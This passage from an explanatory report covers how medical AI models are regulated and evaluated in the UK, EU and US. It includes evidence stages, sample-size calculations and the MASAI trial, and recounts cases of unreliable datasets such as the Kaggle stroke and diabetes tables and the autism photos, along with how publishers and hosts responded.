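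British hospitals may use an exempt device only on their own premises or nearby, and they cannot transfer it to another legal entity, even for free. A hospital trust that gives its model to a neighbouring trust for use on patients counts as a manufacturer placing a product on the market and must complete the full assessment. The MHRA is considering ways to make such transfers easier.

### The EU AI Act

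The EU's AI Act applies alongside device law, but it has two exclusions for research. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

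A team that trains a model on public X-rays and publishes the results is probably outside the Act. If a study also informs care, the words "sole purpose" are hard to apply, as they are in PhysioNet's agreement. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing as often blurred. A silent trial, for example, looks like real-world testing, but nobody's care depends on the result.

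*Ethical and Regulatory Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Research* argues that device rules do not apply while a model is still in training and cannot yet do its job, because a study cannot yet be testing its safety or performance. Data protection law and research ethics still apply. The argument is convincing for early training, but it gives less guidance on a model that already works fairly well and keeps learning from new patients.

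The Act's main duties for medical devices are still some way off. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 8, 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately;
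- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

Device law already applies in full, so the postponement does not let anyone use an unauthorised model on patients. The July law also lets makers of high-risk AI for regulated products test it in real-world conditions under the AI Act, subject to safeguards. They must still follow any device rules on such studies.

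The relationship between the AI Act and the device rules may change again. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), it has also proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. A developer planning a European product should start with the device rules, because they will matter whether or not the proposal is adopted.

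### Five stages of evidence

A team that has permission still needs to find out whether its model helps. Teams usually expose patients to the model gradually, so that they can catch faults in a cheap early study before anyone relies on the output.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Runs the finished model on stored data from other hospitals or periods | Whether accuracy carries over | Whether the model works with live data |
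| Silent trial | Runs it on live data and hides the output from staff | Technical failures, the number of alerts, current accuracy | How staff would respond |
| Early live evaluation | Lets a small group of clinicians use the output under supervision | Misunderstandings, extra work, near misses | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Assigns patients, days or clinics to care with or without the tool | The effect on care and health | Whether the effect lasts or holds elsewhere |
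| Monitoring | Keeps checking the tool after adoption | Falling accuracy and rare harms | What would have happened without it |

In external validation, the team should fix the model and its cut-off before looking at the new data. If the team adjusts the cut-off to suit the second hospital, it has used that hospital's data to build the tool and needs a third hospital for the test. Poor results at this stage are useful because they come before any patient has been put at risk.

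A silent trial reveals problems that usually don't show up in stored data. Images may arrive late or in an unexpected format, or a blood result that the model needs may not be ready when the doctor has to decide. The team can also count how many alerts staff would receive on a normal day, because a sepsis model that was accurate on stored data may still be useless if it interrupts each nurse 30 times a shift.

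Early live evaluations are small studies that focus mainly on how people use a model. Researchers following DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for these studies, describe the users and their training, how often users followed the model's advice, and any errors or harms. They might find, for instance, that junior doctors interpret a score of 0.75 as a 75% chance of disease. The team can then change the screen or the users' training before a large trial, because changes would be much harder to make halfway through one.

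A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the tool makes a difference. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds items about AI to the general CONSORT guideline for reporting trials. These cover the model version, how investigators handled poor-quality inputs, how the output contributed to decisions, and what mistakes the model made. Randomising individual patients can cause problems, because a doctor who learns from the AI's output on one patient may treat the next one differently. Randomising whole days or clinics reduces this effect but usually requires more patients.

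Monitoring should be most intensive at the start. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Staff can begin with checks that don't require knowing the right answer. If the share of X-rays that a model flags rises from 34% to 45% in a month, either the patients or the images have probably changed. Experts can then regularly review a random sample, including X-rays that the model did not flag, to see whether accuracy has fallen.

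After an update, a team may have to repeat earlier stages. If the new version makes only small changes to the same task, repeating the external and silent tests might be enough. A new group of patients or a new use is a bigger change, because clinicians may respond to the tool differently. Hospitals that skip these steps can find out too late that a tool misses most of the patients it should detect.

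### How many patients a test needs

Teams often underestimate the size of a useful test. Suppose a team expects a model to detect 90% of cases and wants to estimate this sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximate formula for the number of ill patients is:

1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

This gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139 patients with the disease. Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease, so if only 1% have it, the team needs about 13,900 consecutive patients to find 139 who do. A clinic that takes 50 suitable X-rays a day would need 278 working days to reach that number.

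| Precision for an expected sensitivity of 90% | Ill patients | All patients if 1% are ill | All patients if 30% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 35 | 3,500 | About 120 |
| Within 5 points | 139 | 13,900 | About 460 |
| Within 3 points | 385 | 38,500 | About 1,280 |
| Within 5 points for a group that makes up a fifth of cases | 695 | 69,500 | About 2,320 |

The last row shows why papers so rarely give reliable results for older patients or ethnic minorities. These totals are averages, so a team could by chance recruit 13,900 patients and find only 120 cases. It is safer to keep recruiting until enough cases have appeared.

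A team can save time by collecting known cases from hospital records, as in the Greater Manchester silent trial, but this method leaves out cancers that doctors missed. That trial also included 13,802 ordinary X-rays, about as many as in the calculation above. If 1% of those patients had cancer, following them all up would have found about 138 cases, probably including some that the radiologists had missed.

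Trials that measure health outcomes usually need to be larger still. Suppose 10% of patients die with ordinary care and a tool might reduce this to 9%. A trial would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is one reason researchers often measure accuracy or waiting times instead.

### A breast-screening model that went through several stages

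Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, has gone through more of this sequence than most. A Swedish team led by Kristina Lång first ran an earlier version on 9,581 stored screening examinations. The 19% of examinations with the lowest scores included none of the 68 cancers that radiologists had detected. This suggested that radiologists could safely spend less time on low-scoring images, but the study did not test the effect of doing so.

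The team then ran a randomised trial called MASAI. Two radiologists read each examination in the standard group. In the AI group, one radiologist read most examinations, and two read those the system scored highest, aided by its marks. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported results for about 80,000 women, split almost equally between the groups. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, and the AI group had 44% fewer readings. Radiologists called back a similar share of women in both groups for more tests.

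Detecting more cancers does not always improve health, because some would never have caused harm. The team therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and are often more dangerous. In the 2026 results, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but it supports the conclusion that the new method was no worse. Achieving the same safety with much less reading is a benefit for a screening programme short of radiologists. It would take longer to establish whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

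MASAI and the English X-ray trial had different outcomes partly because the Swedish tool changed how many radiologists read each image and what they saw, while the English tool changed only the order of the queue. Patients in the English trial still had to wait for a CT scan. A team planning a trial should first identify the step that delays patients.

### Authorisation is not proof of benefit

The FDA can authorise a device without a trial showing that it improves patients' health. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have been authorised the same way, so a long series of similar devices can reach the market with little clinical evidence. New drugs, by contrast, normally need large trials before approval.

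Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched FDA's summaries for the registration numbers of clinical trials, then looked for results and publications.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
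| Evaluation of a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient-centred outcome here means one that patients would notice or care about directly, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Radiology had especially little trial evidence, with three trials linked to its 1,059 devices.

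The other 1,354 devices may have been tested, although the study's title could suggest otherwise. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' private ones. They could also have missed a trial that a foreign hospital ran after authorisation if FDA's summary did not mention it. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on a different analysis, in which 505 of 903 AI devices (55.9%) had clinical performance studies at the time of clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of orthopaedic devices had a retrospective clinical analysis, 8.6% had a formal trial and 22.8% had no reported clinical testing.

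Judging by these figures, makers often test whether a device is accurate but very rarely test whether it improves health. The exact number may be somewhat higher than three, but even 30 would be only 2% of the devices. A hospital that buys an authorised tool should therefore ask for the clinical studies behind it and expect to do some testing of its own.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require evidence in three phases. Before clearance, makers would test a device on varied stored data and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, they would study at least 500 patients in ordinary care. After clearance, they would run trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes such as death or serious illness.

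The phases are sensible, but the sample sizes are hard to defend. Abulibdeh and colleagues justify the first threshold of 500 patients partly by noting that most existing trials are smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. If 1% of patients have the disease, a study of 500 would include about five cases. A trial of 2,000 would have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, but few diagnostic tools could reduce deaths that much. It would be better to calculate each study's size from the disease and the expected effect.

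### Whether strict rules keep out useful tools

Testing delays the benefits of a good tool. Trials are expensive, and by the time one ends, the maker may have replaced the version being tested. These problems affect small companies and university hospitals the most.

Some critics think FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software went further than the law required. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints, including from the current chair of the US Senate's health committee, that the guidance added unnecessary conditions and inhibited innovation. FDA's commissioner said the January 2026 revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

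The new policy on single recommendations seems a reasonable response to this criticism, since it mostly relaxes the rules where a doctor has time to check the advice and can see the reasons for it. FDA's other actions that week are less welcome. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), FDA issued the revised guidance without first asking for public comment and withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Unless FDA replaces the 2017 document, developers will have less official advice on what evidence to collect.

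The case against strict rules is strongest where doctors are scarce. People in a city hospital compare an X-ray model with a radiologist, but in a rural clinic without one, the alternative may be that nobody trained reads the image, or that the report arrives after the patient has gone home. A model that misses a fifth of cases could still be a large improvement there. A rule that required it to match a specialist would protect patients from its errors but also deny them its benefits.

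Abulibdeh and colleagues reply that such places often have the least protection against a bad tool. Many poorer countries lack the means to assess AI devices themselves and rely on decisions made in richer ones, where patients, diseases and equipment may differ. A clinic without a radiologist has nobody to notice when the model is wrong. Even a correct alert does little for a patient who cannot get treatment. At the error rates in the earlier screening example, a model would flag 108 of every 1,000 people, only nine of them correctly. If the nearest hospital could see ten of those flagged each month, the last would wait almost 11 months, perhaps behind people who were not ill.

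These replies justify local testing, but not waiting for a perfect trial. A first check can be fairly small. With 35 confirmed cases from local patients, a team can estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious failure. If the model passes and the law allows its use, a health service could introduce it clinic by clinic in random order. The clinics still waiting would provide a fair comparison, and none would wait longer than the rollout required.

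The evidence required before using a model should also depend on what happens when the model is wrong. A tool that suggests an extra look at an X-ray can reasonably start with less evidence than one that sends patients home. In a clinic with no doctor, a tool that sends patients home is tempting because it saves the most work, but nobody may catch the cases it misses. A cautious clinic could start by using the model only to choose which patients to refer first, and keep its existing rules for everyone else.

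## Finding and correcting misuse

Some models are used on patients without going through those stages, and some researchers train models on data that turn out to be worthless. Nobody routinely checks for either problem. Most recorded cases began when one person noticed something odd, and the outcome depended on who had the power to act and whether they had a reason to.

### How misuse comes to light

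Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, reports finding misuse of her team's dataset by checking who had cited it. In two journal papers and a preprint, the same two authors claimed to have used the dataset to detect deception from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Her team had recorded only breathing and skin conductance, which changes with sweating. She and her co-authors explained the errors on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and wrote to the journal and the preprint server. The journal's editor replied within an hour, and within three days the editorial board had decided to retract both papers.

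Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, recognised her own brain scans in a manuscript that a journal had asked her to review. According to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026), the description of the dataset did not match what her team had done, and the journal rejected the manuscript. Bishop expected the authors to try elsewhere, so she searched for their names and found two papers published that year that also purported to use scans from OpenNeuro, the public repository that holds hers.

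Wolsink and Bishop could spot the errors quickly because they had collected the data. Outsiders have to investigate more. More than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported that AI can predict people's blood type from their fingerprints. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that researchers in Australia apparently traced the images to a single collection, which contains no blood-type data. The models may have been highly accurate only because they learned to recognise copies of the same fingerprints.

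If nobody knows who collected a dataset, no owner can correct the record. This was true of two health datasets on Kaggle, which Google owns.

### The Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables

Alexander Gibson, a PhD student in Australia, was looking for data to study prediction models. He found many health datasets on Kaggle but no information about where they came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two popular patient datasets, one for predicting stroke and one for diabetes, against the nine TRIPOD+AI items on the origin of data. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), Gibson's university. Nobody had recorded when, where, why or how the data were collected.

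The web page *Stroke Data* reproduces the short notice that came with the stroke table. The uploader gave the origin as "(Confidential Source)" and added "Use only for educational purposes". In the next line, the uploader asked people who use the dataset in research to credit the author. A researcher could reasonably conclude from this that the uploader allowed research, but it is hard to see how anyone could conclude that the data were suitable for treating patients.

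The tables' contents were suspicious too. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real hospital records usually have many gaps because doctors don't order every test for every patient.

Neither sign proves that someone invented the data. A table of 100,000 patients contains about 5 billion possible pairs. If two random patients had a one-in-a-million chance of matching in every column, there would be about 5,000 identical pairs by coincidence, compared with about 12 in a table of 5,000 patients. An uploader might also have deleted every patient with a missing value. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that either dataset is authentic, and that this is reason enough not to use them for research or patient care.

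The team then searched for papers that describe prediction models built on the two datasets. They counted 124 in their February 2026 preprint and 125 in the version published in *BMC Medicine* in June. The table below combines figures from the published version with some from The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026).

| Where the data ended up | Number |
|---|---|
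| Published studies that built a prediction model | 125, from 32 countries |
| Models with evidence of use in clinical practice | 3 |
| Other models built into a computer or phone tool | 11, of which 2 stroke calculators were still online |
| Medical device patents that cited a model | 1 |
| Review articles that cited the models | 86 |
| Policy documents that cited the studies | 0 |

The evidence of clinical use seems to come mainly from the papers themselves. Retraction Watch describes one article whose authors said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, a second that reported a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors were deploying a model in a local heart clinic. Authors sometimes exaggerate such claims, and there is no report of harm to a patient. But the count would miss any clinic that used one of these models without publishing. The patent belongs to the California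 Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. A citation in a patent does not show that the device relies on the model.

Many of the papers encouraged use in patient care. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Most of the studies had no ethics statement.

Several papers also gave a source for the stroke data, but they contradicted each other. Two cited clinics in Bangladesh, while others cited clinical volunteers, health records from the consultancy McKinsey, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" including the World Health Organization. At most one of these accounts can be true, unless someone merged several sources without saying so. Adrian Barnett, Gibson's supervisor and co-author, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may instead have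 copied a claim from an earlier paper, which is careless but not quite lying.

The 86 reviews matter because readers of a review seldom check the data behind each study it includes. Barnett calls this a kind of laundering. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, for example, is a systematic review in which ten of the included articles used data from Kaggle. They may not all have used this table, but a reader would have to open all ten to find out.

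### How authors, publishers and Kaggle replied

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer about one paper, its corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset and argued that this showed the dataset was "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". Wide use is not evidence that the patients existed, though it might justify using a dataset to compare two algorithms, since both would be tested on the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because the authors could not supply information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

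Springer Nature, which owns *Scientific Reports*, and MDPI had each published 11 of the papers, and Elsevier had published nine. By the time of Retraction Watch's article, Springer Nature had retracted three and was investigating three more. MDPI said its investigation was under way, and Elsevier said it would look into the matter. In July, QUT reported seven retractions in total, about 6% of the 125 studies. Gibson and Barnett had asked for expressions of concern, which are editors' public warnings about a paper, on all 125.

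A Kaggle spokesperson said that the site relies on its users to describe where their data come from, and that the two tables don't violate the terms of service. The spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate", but said people should use these datasets for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. When Gibson complained directly, a representative said Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, then added that it was "unclear what response you are looking for".

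The second argument is fair for data labelled as synthetic. Students need something to practise on, and an invented table puts nobody's privacy at risk. But the notice on the stroke table attributes it to a confidential source, and the description refers to patients. Kaggle cannot expect researchers to treat the table as synthetic when neither the uploader nor the site has said it is.

*Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a case in which a copyright complaint succeeded after a scientific one had failed. While following up the study, Barnett and Gibson looked at two collections of photographs that researchers had used to train a stroke detector. One was no longer on Kaggle. The other, called "droopy", included a picture of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and many of people with Bell's palsy, a facial weakness not caused by stroke.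 Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but this did not get it removed. He then matched four of the photos to a paper in a Canadian dental journal. Some of them apparently showed a child whose family had consented only to that publication. The journal complained about its copyright, and by July Kaggle had taken the dataset down.

On June 29, *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper that was based on the photographs. But the stroke table was still online in July, and researchers were still using it. One new preprint justified using the table by calling it "widely adopted" and stating that more than 100 articles had used it. That number came from Barnett's work, which had counted the articles to warn people about them.

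The data have also spread to other sites. The *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* on the repository Mendeley Data has the same list of variables as the Kaggle table, including the misspelling "Govt_jov" for a government job. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) merges three Kaggle datasets on stroke and heart disease into what its description calls 143,960 patient records. A user would need to trace all three sources to find out whether they include the same stroke table. Deleting the original table from Kaggle would not remove either dataset.

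### Checks that a reviewer or hospital can run

Most of what Gibson and colleagues did requires no special access, and a reviewer could repeat the main steps in an afternoon. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is best to ask the authors before accusing them.

| Check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the data to whoever first released them | No named hospital, date or collector | Fuller documentation exists elsewhere |
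| Compare how other papers describe the source | Different countries or organisations | One author made a mistake and others copied it |
| Count identical rows | Many matches across detailed columns | A large table with few, rounded columns |
| Count missing values | Almost none in supposedly routine records | Someone removed incomplete patients or filled the gaps |
| Search the web for sample images or odd spellings | Celebrities, or the same data under another name | A derived dataset that credits its source |
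| Read the uploader's conditions | "Educational purposes", or no licence | The owner gave separate permission |

The first check should usually be decisive. If the authors can't name anyone who collected the data, the remaining checks can show at most that the table looks realistic, which a competent forger could achieve.

A hospital considering a tool can ask the supplier for the name and version of every training dataset, then search for those names on PubPeer and in Retraction Watch's public retraction database. It should also ask what data the supplier used for testing. A model could in principle learn something useful from synthetic patient data, and a test on data from real patients would show whether it had. But if the supplier tested the model on held-back data from the same doubtful dataset, even a perfect score would show only that the model had learned the patterns in that dataset.

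Researchers can also disclose the problem themselves. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used a public table of 1,000 records. The researchers explain that they could not confirm whether the measurements came from real patients, and that they use the table only as a benchmark for methods. This is much better than inventing a clinic as the source of the data, although someone who reads only the title would still expect a study of genetic disease.

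### Photographs of children labelled as autistic

Publishers acted more forcefully over another Kaggle dataset. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from the internet and uploaded them for training AI to detect autism. He took the half labelled autistic from websites about autism. Nobody had confirmed any child's diagnosis, and the families probably had not agreed to this use.

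In December 2025, The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* described how the publisher learned of the case. Its integrity team was about to investigate one paper when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, alerted it to another. He had noticed "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. Both papers used Piosenka's photographs. The team then searched everything Springer Nature had published and decided to retract 38 papers, conference papers and book chapters. Retracted papers normally stay readable, but the team planned to remove all but one of these, leaving only the title, the authors and the retraction note, so that the children's faces would not stay online.

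Kaggle had removed the original dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and posted the link in Kaggle comments, and other users uploaded what seem to be copies. Those copies and comments disappeared only after The Transmitter asked Google about them. The earlier removal therefore did little to stop researchers from using the pictures.

When a Kaggle user raised the issue of consent, Piosenka replied that the photographs were already public and that nothing could be more ethical than helping to detect autism early. The aim was good, but parents who put a child's picture on a website have not agreed to let strangers use it to train a diagnostic tool. The photographs also could not serve that aim, because nobody could check the labels.

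The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. By March 2026 the response was uneven, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*. Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions, and Elsevier and PLOS had also retracted articles. The engineering institute IEEE had put expressions of concern on 25 papers, while dozens of papers from other publishers had no notice. For Better Science (2026) quotes an expression of concern from April about another paper on autism images, whose authors told the journal that they were not aware of any concerns. This is believable, since many people who use such data are computer scientists who have never had to ask a patient for consent, but they could have read Piosenka's own description of how he got the pictures.

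### Whisper and DeepSeek in hospitals

A developer's warning may have little effect on clinical use if the licence doesn't repeat it. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In the model card, OpenAI recommends against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to write up consultations.

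Whisper sometimes adds text that nobody spoke. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested it on 13,140 short audio segments in *Careless Whisper* (2024) and found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. If a consultation consisted of 50 such segments, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one invention would be about 40%. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, so these figures may not apply to its tool. However, the company deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio.

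Nabla and its customers do not seem to have broken Whisper's licence. It is debatable whether they ignored the warning, because writing a note is not itself making a decision, although the next doctor may well base one on the note. Device law is no clearer, since software that only transcribes speech is probably not intended to diagnose or treat anyone. England, at least, has had a rule since April 2025, when NHS England issued guidance under which tools that also summarise consultations are likely to count as medical devices. Two months later, it warned NHS organisations that products which did not meet its standards were in wide use.

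Hospitals in China began using DeepSeek's language models within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. By early March, at least 300 were reportedly using them, some for help with diagnosis. In *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (2025), Zeng and colleagues asked whether hospitals had adopted the models too fast, because the models can produce convincing but false answers and hospitals that run them locally must handle security themselves.

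DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and its model card has no specific warning about medical use. Chinese regulations on online care from 2022 forbid AI from replacing the doctor or generating prescriptions automatically. Chinese guidance from 2021 treats AI software as a medical device if it analyses data from other devices, such as scans, but generally not if it handles only text, such as a patient's complaints. A hospital that used R1 to suggest diagnoses from written notes, with a doctor making the decision, may therefore have broken no rule, even if it had never tested the model on its own patients.

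### What each remedy can do

A data host can cut off a user who breaks an agreement, and there are a few public examples. The US National Institutes of Health withdrew access to its controlled genetic data from Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, who had used the data for research on race and intelligence that went beyond what the agency had approved. The university dismissed him in 2022. In April 2026 UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, learned that sellers had offered participants' data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. It withdrew access from three research institutions and paused its research platform while it added safeguards. The pause also interrupted the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong.

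PhysioNet doesn't seem to publish a record of users it has suspended. It may have suspended very few, or it may handle cases privately. If it published even an annual count, without names, users could see whether anyone enforces the agreement.

| Remedy | Who can impose it | Recorded example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | The data's host | UK Biobank and three institutions, 2026 | Downloaded copies remain |
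| Expression of concern | A journal or publisher | IEEE, on 25 articles | The paper stays in the literature |
| Retraction | A journal or publisher | Springer Nature, 38 publications | Tools and reviews based on the paper remain |
| Takedown | The website that hosts the file | Kaggle and the stroke photographs | Copies reappear elsewhere |
| Regulatory action | Regulators and state prosecutors | Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Someone must have broken a law |
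| Liability | Courts | No clear case for the Kaggle models | A patient must find out and prove harm |

In the Texas case, the state's attorney general alleged that Pieces Technologies had made misleading claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain its accuracy figures and to tell customers about possible harmful uses. The settlement included no fine. The case is useful because it relied on laws against misleading customers, which apply whether or not a product is a medical device.

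Regulators can occasionally force a company to delete a model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The company also paid $1.5 million. The other remedies in the table would not normally require anyone to delete a trained model, although some contracts, such as Google's for MedGemma, include that requirement.

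Retraction is the most common remedy and works best early. A journal that acts within three days, as in Wolsink's case, may do so before anyone builds on the paper. After several years, editors would also need to tell everyone who wrote a review that included the paper, and someone would need to look for tools based on it. The two stroke calculators still online in June show how easily people miss this last step.

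Takedowns can also cause problems. Kaggle's page for the deleted stroke photographs now shows only an error message, and Kaggle did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how it informs a dataset's users. Researchers who had already downloaded the pictures would have no reason to think anything was wrong. It would be better to delete the files but keep a page that explains the removal. For a table that identifies nobody, like the stroke data, a prominent warning might be better than deletion, because reviewers could still inspect the file and compare it with new copies.

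### Who has the power and a reason to act

Kaggle could warn the most people at once, but it has little reason to. It hosts over 550,000 datasets, most of them unrelated to medicine, so checking each by hand would be impractical. It also gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets. Kaggle has more reason to act on copyright complaints, because ignoring one can expose it to a lawsuit. Barnett told Retraction Watch that he will use copyright complaints again. They work only when someone owns the pictures and wants to complain, so they wouldn't help with a table of invented patients, which has no such owner.

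Kaggle could concentrate on the few health datasets that appear in many papers. Its staff could ask the uploader for a source and, if the uploader does not answer, put "origin unknown, not for medical research" at the top of the page. They would not have to decide whether the data are real.

Publishers have more reason to act, because a paper about a model trained on pictures of film stars damages the journal's reputation. Tim Kersjes, who leads investigations at Springer Nature, told MedPage Today that editors and reviewers should catch such problems. But reviewers are unpaid, and those at a computing journal may know no more about medical consent than the authors do. The publisher's automatic filters check for problems such as plagiarism and missing trial numbers and would not detect a dataset like this. Springer Nature searched its own publications, which was more effective than waiting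 for complaints about each paper, and also warned other publishers. Any large publisher could do the same for papers that used the two Kaggle tables.

Universities and funders can discipline researchers, but they also benefit from long publication lists. Hospitals have the most direct interest in avoiding a bad model, because their own patients would suffer, but they often know the least about how the supplier built it. Data hosts that identify their users, such as PhysioNet, are better placed than any of them to stop misuse of their own data, though they can't do anything about a table on another website.

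Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* discusses a more ambitious solution. Felix Ritchie, who helped develop the Five Safes, a widely used framework for safe access to data, wants a register of validated, ethical datasets and wants journals to refuse papers based on any others. In one possible version, medical experts would collect the data, an outside service would certify it, and a blockchain would protect the stored files from tampering. Established data centres already do some of this. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, for example, employs full-time staff to validate new data.

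A register would probably have kept both Kaggle tables out of the medical literature. It could also exclude good data from small hospitals in poor countries if the hospitals can't pay for certification, and their patients are already scarce in public datasets. The blockchain would add little, because it can show that a file hasn't changed since it entered the register but not that the patients in it were real.

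As a simpler measure, Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and repositories require a statement of provenance. A journal could ask authors to name the institution that collected the data and link to that institution's description of the data. Many of the 125 studies could not have met this requirement honestly. Some authors named clinics and organisations anyway, so editors would also need to check with the institution.
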